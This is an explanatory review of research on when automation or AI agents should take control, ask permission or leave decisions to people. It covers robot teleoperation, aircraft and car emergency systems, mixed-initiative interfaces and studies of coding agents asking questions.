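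The researchers tested this system first with a simulated robot and 16 people, then with a real robot and 12 people. In both experiments, a second task sometimes distracted the driver, and sensor noise sometimes made the robot worse at driving itself.

| Robot | Who could switch | Time taken | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Person only | 419 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
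| Simulated | Either | 374 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Simulated | System only | 392 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Real | Nobody (joystick throughout) | 366 s | 38.9 | 0 |
| Real | Person only | 328 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real | Either | 350 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |

In the simulation, people were faster and reported a lower workload when both they and the system could switch than when only they could. But the same people had tested the person-only arrangement seven months earlier, so they had more practice by the time they tried the others. On average, the system made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and for four people it made none. So few switches are very unlikely to have saved 44 seconds by themselves. Chiou and colleagues suggest that the system may have helped just by being there, because people felt free to concentrate on the second task. One participant said that if the robot was neglected, "at least it will do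 something meaningful".

The comparison with the system-only arrangement is fairer, because people tried both in the same experiment and in varying order. The right to intervene seems to have been useful but slightly burdensome. When people could switch too, they finished 18 seconds sooner but rated their workload about four points higher, a borderline difference (p = .05).

### Fighting over the joystick

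The real robot searched part of a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals representing disaster victims. People were significantly faster when they could switch than when they had to use the joystick throughout. When the system could also switch, their times did not differ significantly from those in either other condition.

Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to conflicts over control. For example, when a person steered off the planned route to get a better look at a sign, the system detected a lack of progress towards the destination and switched to automatic driving, and the person switched back. A built-in delay of a couple of seconds between the system's switches did not prevent these conflicts. Some participants found the system intrusive, and others thought it unnecessary because switching by hand was easy.

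People took longer in runs where the system switched more often (the correlation was 0.68). The conflicts may have slowed them down, or slower drivers may have triggered more switches.

A right to switch back is weaker than a veto because the person loses control first and then has to recover it, possibly in the middle of a manoeuvre. With a veto, the system would announce the switch a few seconds ahead, and a person who was inspecting a sign could stop the switch without letting go of the joystick. The drawback is that the robot would stand idle for those few seconds if its driver had turned to something else. Chiou and colleagues suggest a similar interface, through which the person and the system negotiate and the person can refuse to hand over control during a manoeuvre.

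Consent would also have prevented these conflicts, but it would have made the system less useful to distracted drivers, who might not notice the request. The trigger could mistakenly interrupt someone who was driving deliberately or fail to help someone who had stopped driving. A veto suits this situation because the people the trigger would wrongly interrupt are already attending to the robot, so they are likely to notice the announcement and object. The invented cockpit example was less favorable to a veto because the pilot was equally likely to miss good and bad proposals.

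### How much was practice?

Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023) measured the effect of practice in *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* by having 20 people drive a simulated robot along the same course five times. Only the person could switch in one group of ten, while either the person or the system could switch in the other. Everyone first had 20 to 25 minutes of training and had to pass a test.

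Both groups improved by about ten seconds between the first run and the fifth, to 280 seconds for the person-only group and 282 seconds for the other. The groups did not differ significantly in time or workload. An experienced operator finished in about 272 seconds with either arrangement, so the participants still had room to improve.

Chiou and colleagues conclude that practice partly explains the advantage of mixed-initiative control in the first simulation. Practice may not explain all of it, because ten seconds is much less than 44, but the courses and the amount of practice differed.

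Practice could also change the results for consent. The Army aviators had only ten minutes with each combination of display and handoff, after short practice runs. With more experience, they might have learned which prompts they could accept without much thought. They might also have started accepting every prompt, which would save effort but remove most of the protection that consent provides.

Chiou and colleagues see a use for a system that can switch by itself, even if it brings no advantage in speed. For example, a robot that loses contact with its operator could drive back to base on its own. If it needed the operator's consent, it would wait for an answer that couldn't arrive, but if the operator only had a veto, it would set off once the time to object had run out.

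## When should a machine take control without asking?

A machine should take control without asking when waiting for an answer is likely to do more harm than acting by mistake. After their experiment with Army aviators, Vogl and colleagues recommended forced handoffs only in emergencies, but this does not settle what counts as an emergency. That depends on how often the machine is right, how likely the person is to respond in time, and how much worse it is to miss a hazard than to intervene unnecessarily. Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has argued since the 1990s that authority should sometimes pass to the machine, even in systems that normally leave the final decision to a person.

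### Aborting a take-off

Inagaki's main example is an engine failure while an aircraft is speeding up along the runway. The pilot can stop, or continue the take-off and make an emergency landing. The choice depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1 and continue otherwise, because at V1 or above there may not be enough runway left to stop.

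The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide, and start slowing the aircraft if necessary. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control*, points out that the alert may be false and that a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. A pilot who isn't sure what has happened may hesitate.

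Inagaki used a probability model to compare the expected losses when the pilot decides and when the computer does. In the model, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these cases, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

During takeoff, a second's hesitation matters little at low speed because plenty of runway remains. Near V1, it can carry the aircraft past the point where stopping is safe before the pilot has decided whether to stop or continue. A computer that decides sooner can therefore be useful even if its diagnosis of the failure is no better than the pilot's.

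Improving the display seems less drastic than letting the computer take control. The message "engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki concluded that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display showed them directly whether to go or abort. When he tested this with Takae and Moray in 1999, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass between the person and the computer did.

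### A rule for acting at once

The same trade-off applies to other alarms. Suppose a machine detects a hazard and can either act at once or warn the person and leave the action to them. Let

- *q* be the chance that the alarm is right,
- *r* be the chance that the person responds in time to a real hazard,
- *M* be the cost of a missed hazard, and
- *F* be the cost of a false intervention.

If the machine acts at once and its action works, the only cost comes from false alarms, and averages (1 − *q*)*F* per alarm. If the machine only gives a warning, and the person always rejects false alarms, the only cost comes from real hazards that the person doesn't deal with in time. This averages *q*(1 − *r*)*M*. Acting at once is therefore better when

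(1 − *q*)*F* < *q*(1 − *r*)*M*

Suppose that 95% of alarms are right, a missed hazard costs 100 and a false intervention costs 10.

| Chance that the person responds in time | Average cost of acting at once | Average cost of warning | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 38 | Act |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 0.095 | Warn |

The two harms are equal when the person responds in time to about 99.5% of real hazards. Someone with a minute to respond might manage that, but someone with one second almost certainly wouldn't. So even if the machine is equally reliable in both cases, it could be right to let it take control without asking in the second but not the first.

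Real people sometimes act on false alarms. If they do so with probability *w*, and their mistake costs as much as the machine's would, acting at once is better when

(1 − *q*)(1 − *w*)*F* < *q*(1 − *r*)*M*

If a person responds in time to 99.9% of real hazards but also obeys more than 81% of false alarms, the machine does better to act at once than to ask. A person could easily obey that many, because the simplest way to respond so reliably to real hazards is to obey every alarm without checking it. Asking someone who does this adds delay and gives no protection against false alarms.

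### Rare emergencies and false alarms

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make a similar comparison for cars, but without quantifying the consequences. To prevent an accident by braking automatically, the computer must recognise both that there is danger and that the driver isn't braking. A warning also requires the driver to respond, so automatic braking is always at least as good at preventing accidents.

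However, both systems produce false activations equally often. A needless warning is annoying, whereas needless emergency braking could cause a rear-end collision. Deciding when automatic braking is worthwhile therefore requires weighing this risk against the additional accidents it prevents.

The problem is worse when emergencies are rare. Suppose a detector recognises 99% of emergencies and mistakes only one safe moment in 1,000 for an emergency. If there is one emergency in every 10,000 checks, only about 9% of its alarms will be right. Warning a person is then better than acting at once, even if the person misses four out of ten real hazards. With the same losses as before, the average loss per alarm is 3.6 for warning and 9.1 for acting at once.

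False alarms also make warnings less effective. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. Designers therefore can't use tests with a perfect detector to estimate how people will respond to a less accurate one.

Designers also can't assume that capable people will notice every alarm. The review *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020) describes people under pressure failing to hear alarms or persisting with a plan that no longer makes sense, such as trying to land in bad weather. People with a greater capacity for processing information were no less likely to miss unexpected signals.

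### Warning drivers or acting for them

The rule doesn't account for whether people will accept a machine that acts on its own. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999) considered such authority necessary for safety but were unsure people would accept it. They published another study of trust in 2000, on managing faults under time pressure. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites it and six other works for the general claim that adaptive automation has benefits such as better performance and lower workload.

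Inagaki and Itoh (2006) compared acceptance and safety directly in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*. Ten students drove a simulator at about 80 kilometres per hour while answering a sum every three seconds, which took up some of their attention.

In one situation, the driver's lane was closed ahead and a faster car was approaching in the blind spot. If the driver began to change lanes, the computer either gave a spoken warning or cancelled the steering. In another, a faster car cut in front and braked hard, and the computer either gave a warning or applied the brakes. The table shows the number of collisions out of 20 in each situation.

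| Situation | No help | Warning | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the blind spot | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Car cutting in and braking | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Warning drivers and acting for them both seem to have prevented collisions, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Everyone drove without help first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The significance tests also counted each of the 10 drivers twice in each situation, as if there had been 20. The differences between warning and acting are too small to show which was safer.

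People rated the warning and the cancelled steering about equally effective but found the warning more acceptable. For braking, acceptance did not differ significantly. This fits Inagaki and Sheridan's view that people resist being stopped more than being helped.

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) appear to describe the same experiment in *Support by Warning or by Action*, and add that participants accepted action by the system as long as it couldn't surprise them. Inagaki and Sheridan later described automatic action as the better way to prevent accidents in both situations, but the 2006 results don't show this for lane changes. Inagaki and Sheridan also report that the computer in these experiments never misjudged the traffic or the driver, so the experiments left out the false alarms that make automatic action risky.

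One compromise is for the machine to resist an action without making it impossible, for example by stiffening the steering wheel. A driver who knows that the lane is clear can then push harder and change lanes anyway, but so can a driver who wrongly believes it is clear. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) found that warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and that drivers' mistaken reasoning could also undermine this softer protection.

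### How long to wait for an objection

There may not be time to give the person a few seconds to veto the machine's action. Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh (2005), in *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation*, simulated a car using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead. Both cars were travelling at 100 kilometres per hour when the one in front braked harder than the cruise control's ordinary braking could handle.

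The researchers compared three designs. The first only alerted the driver, and the second also applied the emergency brake if the driver hadn't responded within two seconds. The third alerted the driver and braked at the same time. Inagaki and colleagues call the third design level 6.5 because it falls between giving the person time to veto an action and telling them only after the machine has acted.

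The simulated drivers became less attentive after the cruise control handled ten slowdowns in a row without alarming them. The table shows the number of collisions in 5,000 runs when one in ten of the earlier slowdowns had alarmed the driver.

| Design | Cars 80 metres apart | Cars 50 metres apart |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Alert, then brake after two seconds | 0 | 1,280 |
| Alert and brake together | 0 | 0 |

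The two-second wait for a veto was harmless at 80 metres but often led to a crash at 50. Shortening it to one second might not help, because the driver would have hardly any time to hear the alert, understand it and object, and a wait too short for that only delays the machine's intervention.

These collision rates reflect the researchers' assumptions about drivers, not measurements of real ones. The simulation also had no false alarms, so braking at once had no drawbacks. When there is more time, a veto may be worth having. In a simulated emergency procedure at a nuclear reactor, described in Inagaki's 2003 chapter, a veto led to the shortest expected completion time. Acting without a veto produced the lowest workload, so the choice also depended on whether the designer wanted to minimise time or workload.

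A machine can sometimes save time by preparing to act. *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) describes a driver who keeps checking the mirror for a chance to change lanes. The computer infers that the driver may not be watching the car ahead, so it readies the emergency brake without telling the driver. If the car ahead doesn't slow down, the computer cancels the preparation and the driver never finds out. A wrong inference does almost no harm, so the computer can ready the brake on much weaker evidence than it would need to apply it.

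### Preventing a crash into the ground

Inagaki argues that a simple automatic action, retracting the speed brakes, could have prevented the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots had extended the speed brakes, panels that help an aircraft slow down and descend. When a warning sounded that they were too close to the ground, they immediately tried to climb but forgot to retract them.

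A computer that retracted the speed brakes at full thrust would almost always be right, because it is hard to imagine why a pilot would want both together. A mistake would probably do little harm. Retracting the brakes would also help the pilots do what they were already trying to do.

The automatic ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft has much more authority. As Inagaki describes it, the computer first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does so forcefully, the computer doesn't intervene. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and flies the manoeuvre itself.

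Inagaki classes this as level 6, at which the human can veto the machine's action. But in his description, the pilot prevents the takeover by pulling up, rather than by refusing it. The pilot can decide who performs the manoeuvre but not whether it happens. Taking control here is easier to justify than cancelling a lane change, because a pilot hardly ever has a good reason to fly into the ground. A pilot who has blacked out also can't respond to any warning.

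Waiting longer before taking control can make false interventions rarer. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer can assess a situation better if it waits, but a later warning leaves the person less time to respond. A computer that acts automatically can wait until almost the last moment when its action would still work. By then, a pilot who was flying low on purpose would normally have started to climb, so a pilot who hasn't is more likely to need help.

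*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* proposes a similar safety net for warships. It would step in if, for example, a hostile missile came within a set distance and the crew had not engaged it. But the crew might be deliberately putting off the decision because its consequences could be serious. Shooting down the wrong aircraft could be as bad as missing a missile. If the crew have seen the object and are holding fire, that is some evidence that the computer has misidentified it, and its identification should be given less confidence.

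### Who answers for a mistake?

Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that designers can easily eliminate false interventions. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed hazards, and drivers differ in skill and in how much risk they accept. A driver may consider a gap in traffic safe when the computer, set for a more cautious driver, classifies it as dangerous.

Automatic action also makes it less clear who is responsible. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, accepts that emergency braking the driver didn't order is not fully compatible with this requirement. But Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame people for an accident they had almost no time to prevent, just because they had formal authority.

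If a car only warns its driver, people may blame the driver for a missed hazard, but if the car brakes for no reason, they will probably blame the manufacturer. A manufacturer might therefore design the car with more weight on avoiding unnecessary braking than the people in the car would choose.

### Relying on rescue

In 2011, Inagaki reported that emergency braking systems in Japan braked to reduce the damage from a collision, not to avoid it. The authorities feared that drivers would stop paying attention if they expected the car to save them.

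Inagaki thinks the fear that drivers will rely too much on automation may be exaggerated for systems that act only in emergencies. Emergency braking lasts a few seconds, so drivers can't use the time they save for anything else, and relying on it would put their lives at risk if it failed. But drivers who expect the system to rescue them might rely on it before any emergency, for example by looking at a phone throughout the journey. In the simulator experiment by Cabrall and colleagues, drivers looked away from the road more when they had automatic steering as a backup.

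Warnings can cause the same problem. In another part of their 2005 study, Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh tested how quickly 20 students braked when the car ahead slowed sharply. The students took 1.62 seconds on average before they had an alert system and 1.29 seconds once they were used to correct alerts. When the alert then failed to sound, they took 2.63 seconds, about a second longer than without the system. A missed alert made them more careful for a while, but their trust soon recovered.

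Reliance is therefore a reason to prefer warnings only if people rely more on a machine that acts. In the simulation of the three braking designs, with the cars 50 metres apart, the design that waited two seconds before braking led to 1,280 collisions when drivers relaxed after ten uneventful slowdowns. The design that only alerted drivers led to 19 when they took 20 uneventful slowdowns to relax. A car that brakes late could be more dangerous than one that only warns, if it makes drivers less attentive. Braking at once still prevented every collision, but the simulated emergency brake always worked.

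### Giving control back

The argument for letting a machine take control in an emergency doesn't justify letting it return control without the person's agreement. Inagaki discovered this while testing a car with automatic lane keeping on expressways around Tokyo, where he was imitating a tense driver by gripping the wheel tightly. The computer wrongly inferred from the force on the wheel that he wasn't actively driving, and announced that it would hand the steering back in a few seconds.

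Inagaki heard the message but didn't understand it. When he reached a gentle curve, he expected the car to steer itself, but it went straight on and crossed the edge of the lane. The computer had treated his silence as consent, although the situation was not urgent.

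## When should an AI agent act, and when should it ask?

An AI agent should ask when the answer could change what it does and a wrong guess would do more harm than interrupting the user. An agent here is a language model that can use tools to take actions such as editing files, running code or sending messages. A programmer might tell one to fix a login page and then leave it to work for between a few seconds and most of an hour.

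Programmers who approve each action before it happens have a right of consent. If they let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong, they are more like the robot drivers who could switch back, because the agent may make a mistake before they intervene. They can also wait for the agent to stop and ask, in which case they don't have to monitor it but must rely on it to detect when it needs a person.

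### A rule with two thresholds

Eric Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out when a program should act, ask or do nothing. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask first, or do nothing.

The rule requires a score for each possible outcome, from 0 (worst for the user) to 1 (best). The scores in this table are invented.

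| What the program does | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected scores are

act = 0.2 + 0.8*p*

ask = 0.8 + 0.1*p*

do nothing = 1 − 0.6*p*

A program that can't ask should act when *p* is above 0.57. In general, this threshold is

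*p*\* = *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

where *H* is the harm of an unwanted action compared with doing nothing (0.8 here) and *B* is the benefit of a wanted one (0.6).

If the program can ask, it should do nothing when *p* is below 0.29, ask when *p* is between 0.29 and 0.86, and act when *p* is above 0.86. For example, when *p* is 0.6, asking scores 0.86, acting 0.68 and doing nothing 0.64.

Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. If questions are annoying enough to reduce the scores for asking to 0.7 and 0.5, asking is never the best choice. But if the action might wrongly delete a database, and that outcome scores −10, asking with the original scores is worthwhile unless the program estimates a probability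 above 99% that the user wants the action.

LookOut also waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because Horvitz had found that people spent more time on them before they were ready for help. If the user didn't answer, LookOut apologised and disappeared without acting. It treated silence as a refusal, unlike the car that handed the steering back to Inagaki.

The rule works well only if the probability and the scores are accurate. Horvitz let users set the two thresholds directly, and some recent agents also use a set threshold. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has a model rate from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open, and requires it to ask when the rating is above a set level. This is simple, but a single threshold would treat an unclear request to delete a list the same as an unclear request to sort one. The model also has to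 notice that something is missing before it can give a high rating.

### What is an answer worth?

Newer versions of the rule compare individual questions. In *Value of Information* (2026), the agent estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision on average. It picks the most useful question and asks it only if the improvement is worth more than the user's effort. A question doesn't improve the decision if every possible answer would lead to the same action, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a general form of this condition. The exception is a question whose answer gives the agent permission it didn't have.

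People may follow a similar rule. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when even their best available action risks a much worse result than they could achieve if they knew everything relevant.

An agent can also learn from acting, because the user may correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes the value of this information in its calculation, which makes acting more attractive than in Horvitz's model.

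In one example from *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, a user wanted a program to "organize" a list. One agent asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Another assumed ascending order and wrote the code, which the test counts as a failure.

Suppose that 80% of users want ascending order, that answering a question takes 15 seconds, and that correcting a wrong guess takes 40. Guessing wastes an average of eight seconds, so the model that guessed made the better choice. If the user would discover the mistake only after an hour of work that depended on it, guessing would waste an average of 12 minutes, and the agent should ask.

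An agent that notices a gap in its instructions can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, distinguishes this from asking and from not noticing the gap. A stated assumption is less work for the user than a question and makes a mistake easier to find, if the user reads it.

### Help that arrives unasked

Programming assistants give researchers a new way to compare help that people request with help that the machine offers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, had 65 students write code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions unasked. It made these suggestions when a student paused, or immediately after the code produced an error, and nothing in the code changed unless the student chose to change it.

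Each student tried one of three proactive versions.

| Proactive version | Increase in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions, with a preview of the edited code | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were significant. The version with more frequent suggestions waited as little as five seconds between them instead of 20, and showed five at a time instead of three. Students often found this version distracting, although it also improved their results.

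However, the ordinary chatbot couldn't see the student's code, and the proactive ones could. Some students gave this as their reason for preferring the proactive version. The improvement may therefore come from access to the code rather than from offering help unprompted. A fairer comparison would include a chatbot that could see the code but responded only when asked.

Still, the comments suggest that having to ask was itself a burden. One student using the ordinary chatbot "really wasn't sure what to ask for". People using the button in the simplified cockpit only had to decide when they wanted help, but chatbot users also have to decide what help they want and put it into words.

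*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared coding assistants that used the same language model and instructions. Eighteen computer science students each did three tasks, one with an assistant that only answered requests and two with assistants that could also send messages and edit the code unasked. One of the proactive assistants had a cursor that showed where it was working, and conversations attached to particular lines of code.

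| Measure | On request | Proactive | Proactive, with visible cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to interpret each response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Feeling of disruption (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Awareness of what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Pu and colleagues conclude that proactive help made programmers more efficient, but the students in their study didn't finish significantly faster. The main evidence for efficiency is that the students spent less time interpreting each response. That may be because the messages were simpler, since an assistant that comments without being asked can mention small things that nobody would bother to ask about.

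Students found both proactive versions significantly more disruptive than the assistant that waited. They were also less aware of what the assistant was doing when it acted unasked and had no visible cursor, much as Woods and Sarter would expect of automation that acts without instructions and gives weak feedback. Pu and colleagues report that the cursor and attached conversations reduced these problems. The averages are consistent with this, but neither difference between the two proactive versions was significant.

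The experiment also shows that inactivity can be a poor trigger for offering help. The proactive assistants offered help when a student had been inactive for a while, assuming the student had attention to spare, but students said they were often thinking hard at those moments. Offers worked better after a student had run the program or changed several lines, when there was something definite to discuss.

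Professional programmers also seem to prefer help at natural breaks. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 programmers through five days of ordinary work with an assistant that offered to improve their code. The programmers opened 52% of the offers that came just after they had saved a finished piece of work to the project's history. Of the offers that came after they had rejected an edit by the AI, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%.

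Programmers spent 45 seconds considering code the AI offered unprompted and 101 seconds considering code they had requested. Kuo and colleagues interpret the shorter time as a sign that well-timed offers suit the programmer's train of thought. But programmers probably ask for help with harder problems, where the code takes longer to check. Only 27% of the programmers rated the suggestions as reliable, so a quick decision wasn't necessarily a good sign.

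Faster work can also leave people knowing less about the result. Some students in Pu and colleagues' experiment felt that the code was no longer theirs, or that they didn't understand it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared an AI that edited people's code directly with one that gave only general guidance in a chat. The paper concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Pilots who let automation do their reasoning face a similar problem when they have to take over.

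The two student experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current models. Better suggestions would probably make unrequested help more useful, but they could still interrupt someone who is trying to think.

### Do agents ask the right questions?

Agents can tell to some extent when a task needs more questions. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) built a multi-agent system for coding tasks with missing information. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. This is consistent with the rule, but an agent that asks more questions on hard tasks can still fail to ask the most important one.

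*CONTRA* (2026) found that models often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask, as in Edwards and Schuster's system. Agents may also ask about things the instructions already cover. *CONTRA* instead looks for questions whose answers would change how the finished program behaves. With a limit of five questions per task, this method best balanced asking necessary questions against avoiding unnecessary ones, for agents built on four models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

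A useful question must also be one the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) includes this criterion in its study of 700 coding tasks with incomplete instructions, in which the agent questions a simulated user before starting work. Simulated users are convenient for testing whether an answer helps, but they don't lose their train of thought, so such tests can't measure how much an interruption disrupts a person's work.

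They also can't show how answering questions affects a person's judgment. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people, who were each given three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each recommendation, and the other half saw it immediately. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a stated requirement.

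In the smart-lock task, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves, and then recommend a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
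| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked the recommendations less. Their acceptance of sound and flawed recommendations rose by similar amounts, so they seem to have become more willing to accept recommendations in general rather than worse at telling good ones from bad.

Some of this was reasonable. When the assistant didn't ask questions, it picked the preferences at random, so its recommendation suited people less well and they had more reason to ask for changes.

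More worryingly, the questions seemed to make people less likely to notice mistakes in the parts they covered. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They also identified the mistake less often (23% against 37%). The random preferences may have contributed, because a person who dislikes an option has a reason to read about it more closely. But a person who has just discussed the installation may also assume that the assistant got it right.

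These people had taken part in the decision and still accepted something they hadn't agreed to, like pilots who approve a new runway without noticing that the altitude limits have been deleted. An agent that asks good questions may therefore need to show how its result meets the original requirements, as well as how it used the answers.

### How often agents stop and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed real-world use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default requires the user to approve each action. New users turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the agent about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45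 seconds.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise, but by stepping in when necessary instead of approving actions in advance. That is plausible, but people who approve every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so interruptions would become more common as approvals declined even if users paid no more attention than before. The figures also don't measure how many mistakes nobody interrupted.

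Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than users interrupted it.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
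| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | They had changed their minds about the task | 5% |

Asking a question first might have prevented some of the interruptions in which users supplied missing context or corrections, but it could hardly have prevented those by users who had changed their minds or already had enough help.

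Independent data are less favorable. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from programmers who had agreed to publish their records. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. After about 46% of their prompts, users corrected the result, rejected it or reported that it didn't work.

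Baumann and colleagues note that the agent stopped much less often than in Anthropic's data, but don't establish why. Their volunteers work on public projects and may not be typical. The two studies may also have counted different things, since many of the stops Anthropic lists, such as those to gather test results, aren't requests for clarification in the ordinary sense.

They suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to ask for guidance. But the 46% doesn't prove that agents ask too little. Programmers may find it easier to correct a draft than to answer questions about code that doesn't exist yet. If so, frequent corrections are a sensible way to work. To find out, researchers would have to check how many corrections concerned something the agent could have known to ask about, and how much work each correction undid.

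### Where the comparison with cockpits breaks down

In the cockpit experiments, everyone knew what good steering was, and the system had to work out whether the pilot needed help with it. An agent often has to work out what the user wants. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues separate uncertainty about the user's wishes from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. For example, an agent may be able to write two good versions of a login page but not know which the user would prefer. Making the agent more skilful wouldn't solve this problem, and neither would measuring the user's workload.

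Users may not know what they want either. Someone who has asked for a better login page may find out only when they see a draft, whereas a pilot can decide whether to hold a course without first seeing a sample of automatic steering. When the user needs to see a draft, a quick attempt that is easy to throw away is more useful than a question.

An agent's actions are also much harder to predict. A pilot who agrees to automatic steering knows roughly what it will do in the next minute, but a programmer who agrees to a plan may be starting hundreds of actions. The agent will choose some of them only as it works, so approval at the beginning can't cover them all, and approving each one separately quickly becomes impractical. Among actions taken through its public API, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones.

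One compromise is for the agent to ask only before irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that just 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The agent would therefore ask about once in every 125 actions, which is seldom enough for people to read each request properly. But it would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably, and reversible mistakes can still do damage. For example, a faulty payment page may overcharge customers for a day before anybody restores the old one.

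Of the differences between AI agents and cockpit automation, time most favors asking. A pilot near V1, the takeoff decision speed, has only a second or two, so for urgent hazards it is often better for the machine to act at once. Most software can wait, so an unanswered question usually causes a delay rather than an accident. This makes asking for consent more attractive for agents than for cockpit automation. Acting unless the user vetoes it is less attractive, because a user who is away from the computer can't object in time.

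Waiting for an answer can still waste hours. A programmer who leaves an agent to work overnight will be annoyed to find that it stopped after two minutes to ask about the color of a button. The agent would do better to ask what it can before the programmer leaves. If a question comes up later, it can set that part aside, continue with the rest, and ask when the programmer returns.

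## How far can these experiments be trusted?

The experiments can show that a particular design works or fails, but most can't show whether the operator or the system should start changes in the automation. Researchers who compare adaptive with adaptable automation usually vary the timing of the help as well as who starts it. They have also tested so few people that they could easily have missed differences that matter in practice.

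### Who starts the change, and when

If people who switch the automation themselves do better than people whose system switches it automatically, the reason could be that choosing helps them or that the system switched at bad moments. A poor trigger can therefore be mistaken for a fault of adaptive automation in general.

In an experiment by D. A. Montgomery for NASA, participants controlled a process while monitoring two other tasks, one of which the computer could take over. In one arrangement, people started the changes based on their own sense of how demanding the work was. In the other, the machine started them based on measurements of people's performance. A difference between the two arrangements could therefore come from who started the change or from what it was based on. The comparison by Bailey and colleagues has the same problem, and it also tested the brain signal and the button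 in separate experiments.

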